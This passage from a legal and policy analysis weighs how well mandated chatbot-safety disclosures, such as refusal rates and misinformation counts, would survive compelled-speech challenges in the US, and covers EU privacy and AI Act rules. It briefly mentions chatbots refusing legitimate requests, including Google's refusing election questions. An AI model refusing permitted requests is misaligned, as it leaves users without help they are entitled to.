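| Overall refusal rate | Fairly safe | Resembles Texas's high-level statistics |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | Uncertain | Someone must decide what is legitimate |
| Rate of "emotional dependence" | Exposed | Experts may dispute the definition and the harm |
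| Rates of hate speech, misinformation or political bias | Exposed | Close to what the Ninth Circuit blocked |

The wording of a requirement can move a figure up or down this list. If a chatbot refuses election questions, as Google's did, a count of refused questions about how to vote is mostly factual, but a count of refused "election misinformation" requires the company to say what it considers false. Under the People-First bills, a regulator's choice of wording could therefore decide whether part of the law survives a legal challenge.

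The stricter tests also make the evidence on disclosure a legal problem. Under *Central Hudson*, a state that says it wants to make chatbots safer may have to show that publishing the figure directly advances that aim, and a company's lawyers could cite plenty from studies of hospitals and restaurants to argue that it doesn't. A state that says it wants to help customers compare products has an easier case if the figure allows a comparison, which California's referral count hardly does because it has no denominator.

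Companies in the European Union have weaker grounds for refusing to publish. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but courts weigh those rights against a rule's purpose and don't start from a presumption against compelled speech. The Digital Services Act already requires accuracy figures. Privacy law is the tighter constraint there, because an auditor needs a legal basis for reading people's conversations, may use no more personal data than the task requires, and must meet stricter conditions for health data. The AI Act lets a company file an incomplete first report of a serious incident and add details later, though Wei and Heim find its definition of a serious incident somewhat ambiguous.
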